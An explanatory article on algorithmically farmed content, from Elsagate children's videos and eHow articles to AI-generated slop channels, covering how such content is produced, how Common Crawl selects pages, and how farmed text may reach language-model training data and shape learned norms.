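# Algorithmically farmed content in web crawls and its effect on the norms language models learn

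## What farmed content is and how language models learn from the web

Farmed content is media that people or machines produce in volume to capture clicks, views, search rankings or advertising money. Examples include children's videos strung together from popular search terms, how-to articles written for a few dollars each, and news sites that AI tools fill with little human supervision. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of web text that include farmed pages. These pages may influence what the models treat as normal, wanted or acceptable among people, though researchers have measured the pages' presence in training data far better than any such influence.

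Elsagate is the popular name for a wave of odd and often disturbing YouTube videos aimed at small children. The name comes from Elsa, the *Frozen* character who appears in many of the videos, according to The Week's *Does ‘Elsagate’ prove YouTube is too big to control?* In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the artist and technology writer Bridle (2017) described a mild example. Its title begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs" and goes on to include "Learn Colors", "Finger Family" and "Nursery Rhymes". The heads and bodies of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* swap places while a nursery song plays. A little girl from an unrelated film cries when a head lands on the wrong body and cheers when it fits. The channel had only 170 subscribers but had made many videos with the same format, and Bridle reported thousands of channels like it.

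A content farm is a site or network of sites that publishes farmed text. One example was eHow, a Demand Media site that published an article called "How to Massage a Dog That Is Emotionally Stressed". Hiar (2010), in *Writers Explain What It’s Like Toiling on the Content Farm*, interviewed its writer. She had a journalism degree, chose her titles from a list that an algorithm had generated, and had never owned a dog. Demand Media paid about $15 per article, and another of its writers made himself finish at least three an hour.

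The video is close to nonsense and the article might help a dog, but in both cases somebody or something started with search terms and made a work to fit them. The article's writer described this process firsthand, while Bridle inferred it for the video from the title. Each is also one of thousands of items, because a single item earns very little. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) identified the companies' shared premise that online content is profitable only at massive scale.

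The definition therefore depends on purpose and volume, not on quality or on who or what does the work. *In Demand* (2010), a feature in the Columbia Journalism Review, is a laid-off newspaper reporter's account of a week spent writing for Demand. He met a colleague with around 7,000 published pieces who tried to do her best on every one. Her articles count as farmed even though he found them concise and easy to understand. Google has a similar rule for its search engine against "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) applies the rule to automation, human effort and any combination of them. The rule is narrower than the definition here because it covers only search and targets pages of little or no value to the reader.

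It is hard to tell from a single page why it was published. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a filtered collection of web text for training language models. The agent flagged a network of sites whose health and lifestyle articles, apparently machine-translated from Russian, were repeated almost word for word across dozens of domains. Each article looks ordinary on its own, and only the repetition points to a farm. A native speaker judged a sample of 14 documents without knowing where they came from and found one defective, about the same rate as for documents drawn at random. However, 12 of the 14 labels were made before the instructions were clarified to say that fluent text still counts as junk if the page exists to place links, keywords or advertising. The annotator later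 reviewed the early labels but did not judge the documents again, so the low figure does not settle whether the network's pages are junk.

### Borders with neighbouring categories

Spam is the category closest to farmed content. Google defines it as the use of techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems into featuring content prominently, which includes hidden text and hacked pages as well as mass-produced articles. A good deal of farmed content is spam by this definition. A borderline case is a forum comment that thanks the previous poster and ends with a string of keywords for a pizza restaurant. Scripts can post thousands of such comments to raise the restaurant's ranking, so they come close to the definition of farmed content. But they are better classed as spam alone, because they promote another page and are not meant to attract readers themselves.

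Misinformation is false content, whatever the motive behind it. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a running tally by the news-rating company NewsGuard, traced a false claim about the next iPhone's charging port to a TikTok account that posts hoax videos about Apple products for engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as views, likes and shares. Those videos are both farmed content and misinformation. NewsGuard also tracks disinformation sites set up by actors linked to Russia, China and Iran. These sites look just like content farms but fall outside the definition, because their makers seek clicks only as a means to persuade.

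Text is toxic if it contains hatred, abuse or explicit sex. One angry person can write a toxic post that isn't farmed, and the dog-massage article is farmed but contains nothing toxic. The adult keyword farms that Šuppa and colleagues found in the Slovak corpus are both farmed and toxic. Their throwaway domains carry pornographic search tags and sentence fragments stitched together. A list of banned words will find pages like these but miss farmed text that is polite.

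AI-generated text is text written by a language model for any purpose. By March 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages. They counted a site if it had a substantial share of AI-written material, published it without significant human oversight, looked to an average reader like the work of human journalists, and did not clearly disclose its use of AI. A news site that drafts its stories with AI under an effective editor does not meet these criteria. Its text is AI-generated, but using AI this way does not make it farmed. The eHow articles of 2010, by contrast, were farmed text written by people.

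### From a web page to a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and farmed content can enter, drop out or lose its influence at several of them.

The web pages come from a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Most open training corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has saved billions of pages since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) is a study of Common Crawl for the Mozilla Foundation. The archive covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample. The crawler gives priority to domains that other sites link to often, English dominates, and some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block most or all of the crawling. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves the archive uncurated. It keeps hate speech, for example, so that researchers can study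 it, and leaves the cleaning to whoever uses the data.

A saved page is mostly code, with menus and advertisements around the article. Developers run a program to extract the readable text, then filter it. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the makers of FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), first kept pages in the wanted language and then applied heuristic filters. These are fixed rules that drop pages based on countable features such as length or repetition. Some developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores a page by how closely it resembles text chosen as good. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents.

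Developers then decide how much of each kind of surviving text to use. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens and a final mix of about 6 trillion, which combines web pages with academic papers, computer code and other sources. They repeated some of the better-rated text and left other text out. A content farm's share of the text can therefore be quite different in the crawl, the filtered pool and the final mix.

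Pretraining then begins. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. For example, if the text reads "How to massage a dog that is emotionally stressed", the model becomes slightly more likely to predict "stressed" after the preceding words. The program repeats this step across trillions of tokens. The model receives no label showing whether a page was sincere, useful or written to earn advertising revenue, and an encyclopedia entry goes through the same procedure as an eHow article.

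The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Baack notes that such models do not reliably follow instructions and are likely to reproduce problematic or biased material from their training data. In practice, base training has several stages. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on 50 or 100 billion more that included many long documents. The second batch contained instructions and worked reasoning, the kind of text used to train assistants, so even this base model's behaviour does not purely reflect the web.

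Continual pretraining means further next-token training of an existing model on new text. It is a much cheaper way to study the effect of farmed content than training a new model from scratch. At market rates, the computing for the larger Olmo 3 model would have cost about $2.75 million, far too much to repeat for every kind of text a researcher might want to test. However, continual pretraining is a less faithful imitation of what happens when the same text is scattered through a corpus from the start.

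Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself. Other developers have people rank a model's answers and train it towards the favoured ones. Sometimes only a few people do this work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a widely used safety dataset from Peking University that relied on 28 in-house annotators. The norms an assistant learns therefore come from at least two sources, web text and the deliberate training that follows, so a behaviour seen in the base model may be weaker or absent in the assistant.

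### Three senses of learned norms

A model's learned norms are what its outputs treat as normal, wanted or acceptable among people. Ziems and colleagues argue that training data encodes viewpoints and values, and point out that an active minority of users writes most of what is on the web. Content farms increase this imbalance, since one prolific writer or one script can publish thousands of pages. How often something appears in text is therefore a poor measure of how common or welcome it is in life.

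A language model may learn from farmed pages what people do. It can then explain that publishers write headlines that withhold the answer, or that some children's channels fill their titles with search terms. Farmed pages are good evidence of these practices, and a model trained without them would learn less about the web as it is.

A language model may learn from farmed content what people want or will accept, and draw on this when a user asks which video a three-year-old would enjoy or what readers expect from an article about dogs. Farmed content is limited but useful evidence of these preferences. The reporter in CJR could choose from about 270,000 Demand topics on most days, and thought the list showed American interests in finer detail than Google's trending searches. One topic, which someone had apparently wanted to know about, was how to set up a pony ride with no ponies. But Demand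 chose topics partly by what advertisers would pay for, so the list favors interests with commercial value. Video counts are weaker evidence. Bridle put the number of Finger Family videos on YouTube at 17 million or more and warned that bots had made, watched and commented on a great many of them. A model that treated the number of videos as a measure of demand would overestimate how much children, let alone their parents, want them.

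The model may instead acquire its own tendency to write like farmed content. When a user asks for a plain article on calming a nervous dog, for example, it might pad the text, repeat the search phrase and promise a secret in the headline.

One of the three can be present without the others. For example, a model can describe clickbait accurately without producing it, or state correctly that most readers dislike padding and still pad its own writing. Each sense therefore needs its own test. Factual questions can test knowledge, predictions of people's preferences can test the model's picture of what people want, and ordinary requests can test its tendency to act. Base models need extra care because they continue whatever text they receive. When a base model continues a clickbait title with a clickbait article, this shows that it has learned the style, but gives little evidence of what it would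 write if the prompt left the style open.

Whether farmed content matters for learned norms depends on how much of it enters training corpora, how much the filters catch, and whether the remainder changes learned norms, in any of the three senses, after post-training. For text models, the amount includes the written parts of video farms' output, such as titles and descriptions. Filters examine the features of a page, but farmed content is defined by its purpose, so filters may not identify it reliably. Researchers have partial counts for the amount and the filtering. There is hardly any direct evidence on norms, so most of the case has to rely on experiments with other kinds of text.

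## How farmed videos and articles are produced

Farmed-video makers and content-farm operators work in much the same way. They find out what people search for or watch, make cheap items to match, and then make more of whatever earned money. This is easiest to see in children's videos, because their titles contain the search terms.

### The video loop

Makers begin with material that already has an audience. In 2017 this included Disney and superhero characters, *Peppa Pig*, nursery rhymes and "surprise eggs", a genre in which somebody slowly unwraps egg-shaped toys. One surprise-egg channel that Bridle described had published 4,426 videos and collected almost 6 billion views. Some makers uploaded pirated cartoons. Others combined several popular elements in one video and listed them all in the title, so that it could appear in searches for any of them and among the suggestions beside similar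 videos.

The next step is to produce the video cheaply. A friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video made an educated guess that a studio of half a dozen people or slightly more was turning out large quantities of crude animation for advertising revenue. Such a studio can reuse character models and recorded body movements, and small children accept cruder 3D animation than other audiences do. Some makers are less automated. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group, posted about one professionally produced video a week with human actors, yet its titles used the same keyword combinations ("Farm Animals Finger Family", "Safari Animals Finger Family", "Superheroes Finger Family"). Another channel, Videogyan, used no actors and rearranged stock animations and soundtracks several times a week. Bridle judged all this from the finished videos.

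YouTube's recommender, the software that suggests videos and chooses what plays next, then determines who sees the result. Since 2012 it has favoured videos that keep people watching. Long viewing also leaves room for more advertisements. Bridle observed that makers responded by joining nursery rhymes or cartoon episodes into compilations of more than an hour. Autoplay lets a two-year-old who cannot type a search keep watching, and the viewing time counts even if the child is frightened or asleep.

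Finally, makers copy what did well, which can make small advantages grow quickly. Suppose that 90% of the videos in a genre follow one format, which people watch for two minutes on average, and 10% follow another, which people watch for three. If makers divide each month's new videos in proportion to the total watch time each format drew the month before, the second format's share rises to 14% after one month and 56% after six, even if viewers' tastes stay the same and nobody decides that it should take over. Real makers see only some of each other's results, and the recommender changes how often each format appears, which could speed up the shift or stop it.

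Copying of this kind may explain how violence got into videos for toddlers. In the official *Peppa Pig* episode about the dentist, a kind dentist reassures Peppa. On the first page of results for "peppa pig dentist", Bridle found an imitation in which Peppa is tortured, then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and performs a "Learn Colours" dance. Bridle thought it began like a parody and continued like an automatic recombination. Perhaps somebody posts a violent joke, it attracts views, and makers who look only at titles and view counts add its elements to their own videos. Bridle compared this with T-shirts sold online with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Hit Her". A program had inserted words from an unchecked list into a slogan template, and the sellers failed to notice the results.

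Some of the violence was deliberate, though. Many of the *Peppa Pig* videos were obvious parodies in the style of internet trolls, and Bridle also wondered whether advertising could pay for the effort behind some of the live-action videos. The essay convincingly explains where the titles came from, but it cannot show how much of the violence came from copying and how much from people who wanted to shock. It also gives no count of the disturbing videos. YouTube told the press that they were extremely rare and quickly removed. Bridle rejected this, mainly because so many parents were complaining.

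### How common disturbing videos were

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues soon tested YouTube's answer in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*. They collected videos in late 2018, beginning with four sets. They found 1,074 videos using 64 search phrases from the titles of videos posted on a Reddit forum about Elsagate, along with channels that the forum's users had named. They found another 2,342 using 83 phrases from a forum that lists full cartoons. They also gathered 8,391 random videos and 500 that were popular in five countries. They then followed the top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps, collecting about 845,000 videos in total.

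About 5,000 of these videos each received hand labels from two of the researchers and one of 76 students. The researchers dropped the 4% on which all three labellers disagreed, which left 4,797.

| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Appropriate for ages one to five and of interest to them | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at ages one to five, with content inappropriate for them | 929 |
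| Restricted | Aimed at older viewers and inappropriate for under-17s | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Acceptable, but of no interest to toddlers | 1,936 |

"Disturbing" is a broad label here. It covers sexual content and child abuse, but also screams, injections, scary characters and anything for toddlers that American film raters would put at PG, the rating *Frozen* has, or above. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled what a video contained, not why it was made. Papadamou and colleagues suspected that many uploaders were after profit but did not trace any money, so their figures measure disturbing videos and only indirectly farmed ones.

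They then trained a classifier, a program that predicts the labels of videos outside its training data. It used the title, the uploader's tags, the thumbnail image, counts of views and likes, and details such as length, but not the footage. With all four labels, it was right 64% of the time. When the researchers merged disturbing and restricted videos as "inappropriate" and the other two labels as "appropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 71.9% of the labelled videos were appropriate, and a program that always gave that answer would have matched that figure.

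The thumbnail was the most informative input, giving 63.6% accuracy on its own in the four-label test, compared with 45.9% for the title. Disturbing and suitable videos used the same characters and many of the same tags, so the text accompanying a video did little to distinguish them. For example, among the labelled videos from the Elsagate searches and their recommendations, 62.5% of those with "Elsa" in the title were disturbing.

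Across the whole collection, the classifier flagged 1.05% of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos and 0.45% of the 154,957 other children's videos as inappropriate. The Elsagate figure is low partly because most of that group consists of recommendations up to three steps away from the original searches, and many of these are ordinary videos. In the part of the group that people labelled by hand, which stayed much closer to the searches, 36% of the videos were disturbing. A parent who searched for the forum's phrases would therefore have seen a much higher share of disturbing videos than one who browsed the surrounding recommendations.

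Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler who clicks at random to estimate what a child might come across. The program searched for a children's phrase, opened one of the top ten results, and then followed random recommendations for ten steps. It repeated this walk 100 times for each phrase. The walks reached at least one video that the classifier flagged 3.5% of the time when they started from Elsagate phrases with the inappropriate words removed, and 1.3% of the time when they started from other children's phrases.

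Most of the flagged videos appeared near the beginning of a walk, so the search results and their closest neighbours seem to have mattered more than any gradual pull towards darker material. The larger collection shows a similar pattern. In the Elsagate group, about 0.6% of the recommendations beside an appropriate video led to an inappropriate one. The share rose to about 3.3% beside an inappropriate video, but the other 97% led back to appropriate videos.

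The real chance of meeting a disturbing video was probably higher than 3.5%, because the classifier missed some. The researchers checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate during the walks, and found that 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing. If that rate held for the rest, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and caught 286. Five videos are too few for a precise estimate, but even at a third of that rate the classifier would have missed far more than it caught. The simulation is also limited because real children don't click at random, and it covered the main YouTube site, not YouTube Kids, the separate app for children.

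The evidence on removal is clearer. By May 2019, only 20.5% of the videos that people had labelled disturbing were offline, including any that the uploaders had deleted. The disturbing videos in the sample were by then 942 days old on average. The label was broad, so some of them may not have broken YouTube's rules, but the figures suggest that removal was not quick.

### AI-generated videos

AI tools now let people make such videos without a small animation studio. According to Android Authority, a WIRED investigation in 2025 found channels with names such as "Go Cat" that appeared to aim AI-generated body horror at children, featuring Minions, Thomas the Tank Engine and many cats. The content resembles that of the 2017 videos. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described brightly coloured, Pixar-style AI cartoons in which fruit and vegetables tear their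 enemies' bodies apart. Some users made the characters look like members of drug cartels or extremist movements. If those users wanted to spread a cause, their videos are propaganda and fall outside the definition of farmed content.

Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay called AI videos for children an escalation of problems that YouTube already had. Fortune (2026) quoted her in its coverage of a letter from 200 organisations about the videos. She wanted YouTube to deal with the design that keeps children watching as well as with the AI videos.

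The same methods work on adults. In *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab traced 26 channels that published political videos in English and Russian, with sensational titles, thumbnails and narration. Eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together, which suggests that they had one operator or several who coordinated.

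Estimates of how much AI video people see come largely from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Its *AI Slop Report* used two samples taken in October 2025. ("AI slop" is a popular term for careless AI-generated content made in bulk.) Staff identified the channels they considered AI slop among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country. They also opened a new account and watched the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos) that YouTube offered. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were "brainrot", which Kapwing defined as compulsive, nonsensical and low-quality video, often made with AI. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

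The 21% figure comes from one measurement of one account. A recommender adapts to what an account watches, and a different viewer, country or week could have produced a different feed. Whether a video counts as brainrot is also a matter of taste. Kapwing could not tell whether its feed reflected a preference in YouTube's software or the number of such videos that people upload. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a later test by the company, in which AI slop made up 59% of the feed on a new TikTok account. These figures are good evidence that AI video is now an ordinary part of what new users see, but they do not establish its share of all viewing.

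The most-viewed trending channel that Kapwing examined was Bandar Apna Dost, from India, with 2.07 billion views. It had more than 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations, many of them variations on the same set-ups. A South Korean channel, Three Minutes Wisdom, had 2.02 billion views from only 140 videos, which typically show cute pets defeating wild animals. Its profile carried what looked like an affiliate link to an online shop, which would earn the channel a commission on purchases made through it.

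Kapwing estimated each channel's advertising income at slightly more than $4 million a year. It used estimates that the statistics site Social Blade derives from views, and they come to roughly $2 per thousand views. Only YouTube and the channels know how much the channels were paid, if anything.

At about $2 per thousand views, most videos earn very little and a few earn a lot. According to the Daily Dot, Kapwing counted 278 AI slop channels among 15,000 worldwide, with more than 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million a year in earnings. The Decoder reported that the top ten earned an estimated $33.6 million of that, or nearly 30%. It also cited the journalist Max Read, who has found that most makers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage. A maker there can keep going through many failures while looking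 for a format that works.

### What YouTube removes and what it pays for

YouTube can take a channel down or stop paying it. In January 2026 it took down 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Those views were only about 7% of the total that Kapwing had attributed to trending AI slop channels a few months earlier.

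Payment rules affect many more channels. By June 2026, YouTube refused advertising income to channels whose videos were mass-produced or repetitive, including those that looked made from a template. Videos for children had to meet further standards. YouTube's list of low-quality features includes jumbled storylines, meaningless strings of popular keywords, false promises to teach colours or numbers, and familiar characters in inappropriate situations. The list covers most of what Bridle described nine years earlier. Reviewers cannot watch everything, so they concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those with the largest share of watch time. The whole channel can lose its income for a violation, which is a sensible penalty for makers who spread their risk over hundreds of videos.

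In July 2026 YouTube split its rule on mass-produced content into three parts. The rule, as quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), bars payment for generic or repetitive videos, for "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and for AI characters that pose as experts on subjects such as health, law or money. The second part covers videos that rely on emotionally manipulative formulas or are made to shock people purely for views. One example is a series that shows animal after animal in exaggerated distress.

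Press accounts differ on how much this changed. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) described stricter rules from 16 July that do not ban AI video. Tubefilter reported that only the explanation of the rules had changed. YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, supported Tubefilter's reading in an interview covered by Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. He added that the policy applies whether a maker uses AI, computer graphics or neither. YouTube's target is therefore close to farmed content as defined here, since both depend more on purpose and volume than on the tool used.

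Music is an exception. In December 2026, YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). This rule depends on how a track was made, so it would exclude a single carefully made AI song but not large numbers of careless human ones.

The payment rules make new videos less profitable but leave most existing ones online. Halprin told Net Influencer's source that these rules govern who may earn money, while separate guidelines govern what may appear on the site. A channel that loses its advertising income can stay online with its titles and descriptions intact, and can still earn from affiliate links. Suspended makers may also appeal within 21 days or reapply after 90.

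### The text loop

Content farms run a similar loop with a search engine in place of the recommender. They turn people's search queries into titles and publish an article for each. The search engine ranks the articles, and the farms use the resulting traffic to choose their next titles.

Farms earn money from these pages in several ways, and each encourages a different kind of writing. Advertising income depends on visits, which favours headlines that attract clicks and articles long enough to hold several advertisements. Affiliate links earn money when a reader buys something, which favours product comparisons that always end in a recommendation. Farms can also sell links to businesses, because search engines treat a link to a site as a sign that the site is worth visiting. An article written to hold such a link needs no readers as long as a search engine accepts the page as genuine, so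 it can be fluent and still contain nothing that any reader asked for.

A farm depends on its search rankings, so a search engine can ruin it with a single change. In February 2011, Google released an update, now known as Panda, that lowered the rankings of sites with thin, copied or otherwise unhelpful pages. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 12% of searches in the United States. Weak pages could lower the ranking of a whole site, so a farm's few good articles could no longer support thousands of poor ones. Demand Media, the owner of eHow, had gone public a month earlier. Its business shrank over the following years, and paying people a few dollars per article to attract search traffic lost much of its appeal.

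Language models sharply reduced the number of visits an article needs to cover its cost. At Demand's rate of about $15 an article, and with advertising that brings in $5 per thousand visits, an article needs 3,000 visits to pay for its writer, and a lower ranking can easily keep it from getting that many. A language model needs about 1,300 tokens to write a 1,000-word article. At $10 per million tokens, that costs 1.3 cents, which three visits would cover. The advertising rate and token price are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a farm still has to pay for web hosting, domain names and somebody's time to set it up. Even if these expenses made each article cost ten times as much, it would pay for itself after 26 visits.

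Such low costs change how a farm chooses its subjects. Demand had to predict which titles would earn back $15 before it paid anyone to write. A farm that uses a language model can publish an article for every query it can find, see which ones attract visitors, and leave the rest online. It can also treat Google's penalties as a running expense, because replacing a demoted site costs little. NewsGuard has identified thousands of AI content farms, which is consistent with these low costs, although their number alone does not show that they make a profit.

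When a language model replaces paid writers, the articles lose whatever those writers knew or looked up. Demand's freelancers worked fast, but some of them knew their subject or cared about the result. A model that writes without supervision draws on its training text, which can include older farmed articles on the same subject.

### Who selects the material

People and software both influence which videos and articles succeed. People supply the search terms, at least at first, and viewers decide whether to keep watching. The recommender or search engine determines which items are shown. Advertisers pay more for some audiences than others, and the platform's rules make some formats unprofitable.

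Bots also distort engagement figures, as Bridle warned of the Finger Family videos. Papadamou and colleagues found that disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes to dislikes than suitable ones, which they took as a sign of manipulation. But the difference could also arise because toddlers rarely press the dislike button and their parents may not be watching. In the Elsagate group, suitable videos had substantially more views than disturbing ones.

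The result is far from a random sample of human expression. People who watch for hours count for more than those who watch for a minute, and anyone who avoids this material does not appear in its statistics. A toddler on autoplay can count for more than the parent who would have chosen something else. These numbers also don't show by themselves whether viewers were glad they watched. YouTube has started to test a more direct method, a survey asking viewers to rate how much a video seems like AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reported concerns about its accuracy, particularly among creators who make their own videos without showing their faces and feel that YouTube already treats them like AI channels.

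Successful formats still contain information about what holds people's attention, mixed with the effects of ranking and fraud. A program may have assembled the "Wrong Heads" video, but somebody once found the swapped heads funny, and Bridle suspected that the crying in such videos has a rhythm that babies recognise from their own lives. Videos of pets defeating wild animals would not have drawn two billion views if nobody cared about pets.

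Failures also stay online, as the barely watched channel behind the "Wrong Heads" video did, and crawlers save pages whether or not an audience liked them. The pages collected from a farm therefore include both what people responded to and what makers guessed they might respond to. As the cost of making an item falls towards zero, makers can afford more guesses, and the share of items that no audience has selected is likely to grow.

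## How farmed content enters training data, and how much there is

A farm's pages can reach an open training corpus only if a crawler saves them, and each Common Crawl release covers a small part of the web. The November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. According to Baack, Common Crawl's database of known addresses already held about 25 billion in August 2023. The crawler chooses among these addresses mainly based on the links that lead to a page's domain (the registered name, such as example.com), so a page can enter the archive whether or not readers liked it.

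### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader could reach a domain by following links from elsewhere. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines it as a sum of inverse distances:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), over all domains u other than v

Here d(u, v) is the number of links in the shortest path from domain u to domain v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing.

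A farm can't easily raise this score by itself. Suppose an owner registers 1,000 new domains and links them all to one site. If nobody else links to the new domains, they add 1,000 points. Now suppose a newspaper links to the site once, and 60 million domains can reach the newspaper within three links. Those domains can now reach the site within four links, and if they had no path to it before, they add at least 15 million points. In Google's PageRank, each site instead divides its own importance among the sites it links to. Common Crawl considers PageRank easier to manipulate, since a ring of spam sites can inflate its own importance.

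The same arithmetic makes one good link very valuable, and a farm can get such links by taking over an old domain. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites written mostly by language models, gives the example of CGS.org. The domain belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Any surviving links to the Center would still raise the domain's score.

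A domain's rank also limits how many of its pages the crawler may fetch. Nagel's *Common Crawl* (2023), a set of lecture slides by Common Crawl's engineer, lists the limits for 2022. The top domains could each supply up to 35 million addresses. The lowest-ranked domains, and those the crawler had never seen, could each supply up to 1,000, with at most 800 from one host (a name such as blog.example.com). In October 2024, the engineer answered a question in Allison's *URL seeds* (2024) and confirmed that the method was still the same apart from small adjustments.

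These limits prevent one huge low-ranked site from filling the crawl, but owners can get more pages into it by spreading them over many domains. The largest group that He and Govindan traced to a single advertising account had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes, home and lifestyle, with more than 290,000 posts. If the owner had put everything on one low-ranked domain with a single host, no more than 800 posts could have entered a crawl under the 2022 limits. With 18 such domains, up to 14,400 posts could have entered, or about 5% of the total. The Slovak network also used many domains, repeating its health articles across dozens of them. Later crawls can collect more pages from the same sites, because the crawler favours addresses that it has never fetched or has not fetched for some time.

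Common Crawl acts against the worst link networks. In October 2017 its crawler saved 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from a cluster of spam sites on 70,000 domains. The links it found pointed to 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl then capped the number of subdomains per domain and began to look for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. One example in Nagel's slides, 6suqmv2.site, ranked below 33 million other domains but had almost a million subdomains. The blogging service blogspot.com had over 5 million, but it ranked 24th, so the test does not flag it. The test would also miss a content farm with one host per domain and few outgoing links.

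Staff don't aim to remove all spam. Nagel considered some of it acceptable because spam is part of the web, and Baack reports that staff intervene by hand mainly to keep the crawler from getting trapped. The director said that in one kind of trap, 80% of what the crawler fetches can be junk pages from a single network "trying to sell you blenders and stuff".

Website owners can also influence the crawl by listing the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl's crawler follows. They can also mark a link "nofollow" to tell crawlers to disregard it, which the crawler does, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many forums and blogs mark links in comments this way, so keyword-stuffed comments should do little for a farm's rank. Sitemaps, files that list a site's pages for crawlers, are more useful to farms. Nagel's slides describe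 a crawl that drew about 4 billion addresses from 20 million sitemaps. A farm needs search engines to find its pages, so it has good reason to publish a sitemap and little reason to block crawlers.

The crawler saves a page's code as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that many sites use to load their text. Pages that rely on these scripts have little text in the archive, as He and Govindan point out. This probably affects apps and interactive sites more than content farms, since the code of a plain article page, the cheapest kind to publish, already contains its text.

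Common Crawl publishes its rankings of web domains, and marketers have started to use them. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), an article on Common Crawl's blog, describes a free tool by the search consultant Metehan Yesilyurt that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains. Its users reason that a higher-ranked domain gets more pages into the archive, so models trained on the archive learn more about it. Burns thought models cite high-ranking sites so often probably mainly because the sites have genuine authority, though training data might also contribute. If enough marketers believe that a higher rank helps, they will buy links to raise their sites' harmonic centrality, as they have long done for search rankings, and this can affect the crawl even if the belief is wrong.

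### Publishers that block crawlers

Reputable publishers are increasingly blocking AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) found that 10% of the million most visited websites restricted AI crawlers, as did more than 25% of the top thousand. It also found that 34.2% of news outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. The share was 55% among outlets rated high for factual reporting, so the remaining outlets must block it much less often.

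This could raise the share of farmed text even if farms publish nothing new. Suppose a crawl contains 20 pages from news outlets for every 10 from farms that imitate them. If 34% of the news pages disappear and no farm blocks the crawler, about 13 news pages remain for every 10 farm pages. The farms' share of this news-like text rises from 33% to 43%. The effect on a whole crawl would be much smaller, because most pages belong to neither group.

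The percentages are shares of sites, and a site that blocks OpenAI's crawler may still allow Common Crawl's. Common Crawl also cites a paper from the 2025 COLM conference on language models which found that obeying these opt-outs had almost no effect on models' general knowledge, but tests of general knowledge would not necessarily detect a change in what a model treats as normal or wanted.

### The share of AI-generated pages

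Farmed pages are not labeled as farmed, so researchers have instead measured the share of text that language models wrote, which is easier but still difficult. Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate for individual pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They divided domains into six tiers by PageRank, sampled each tier separately, and weighted the results by the number of pages in each group.

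Software that detects AI text makes two kinds of mistake, and the researchers corrected for both. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that a detector flags, and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The total share of flagged pages, q, is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f, and therefore p = (q − f)/(s − f).

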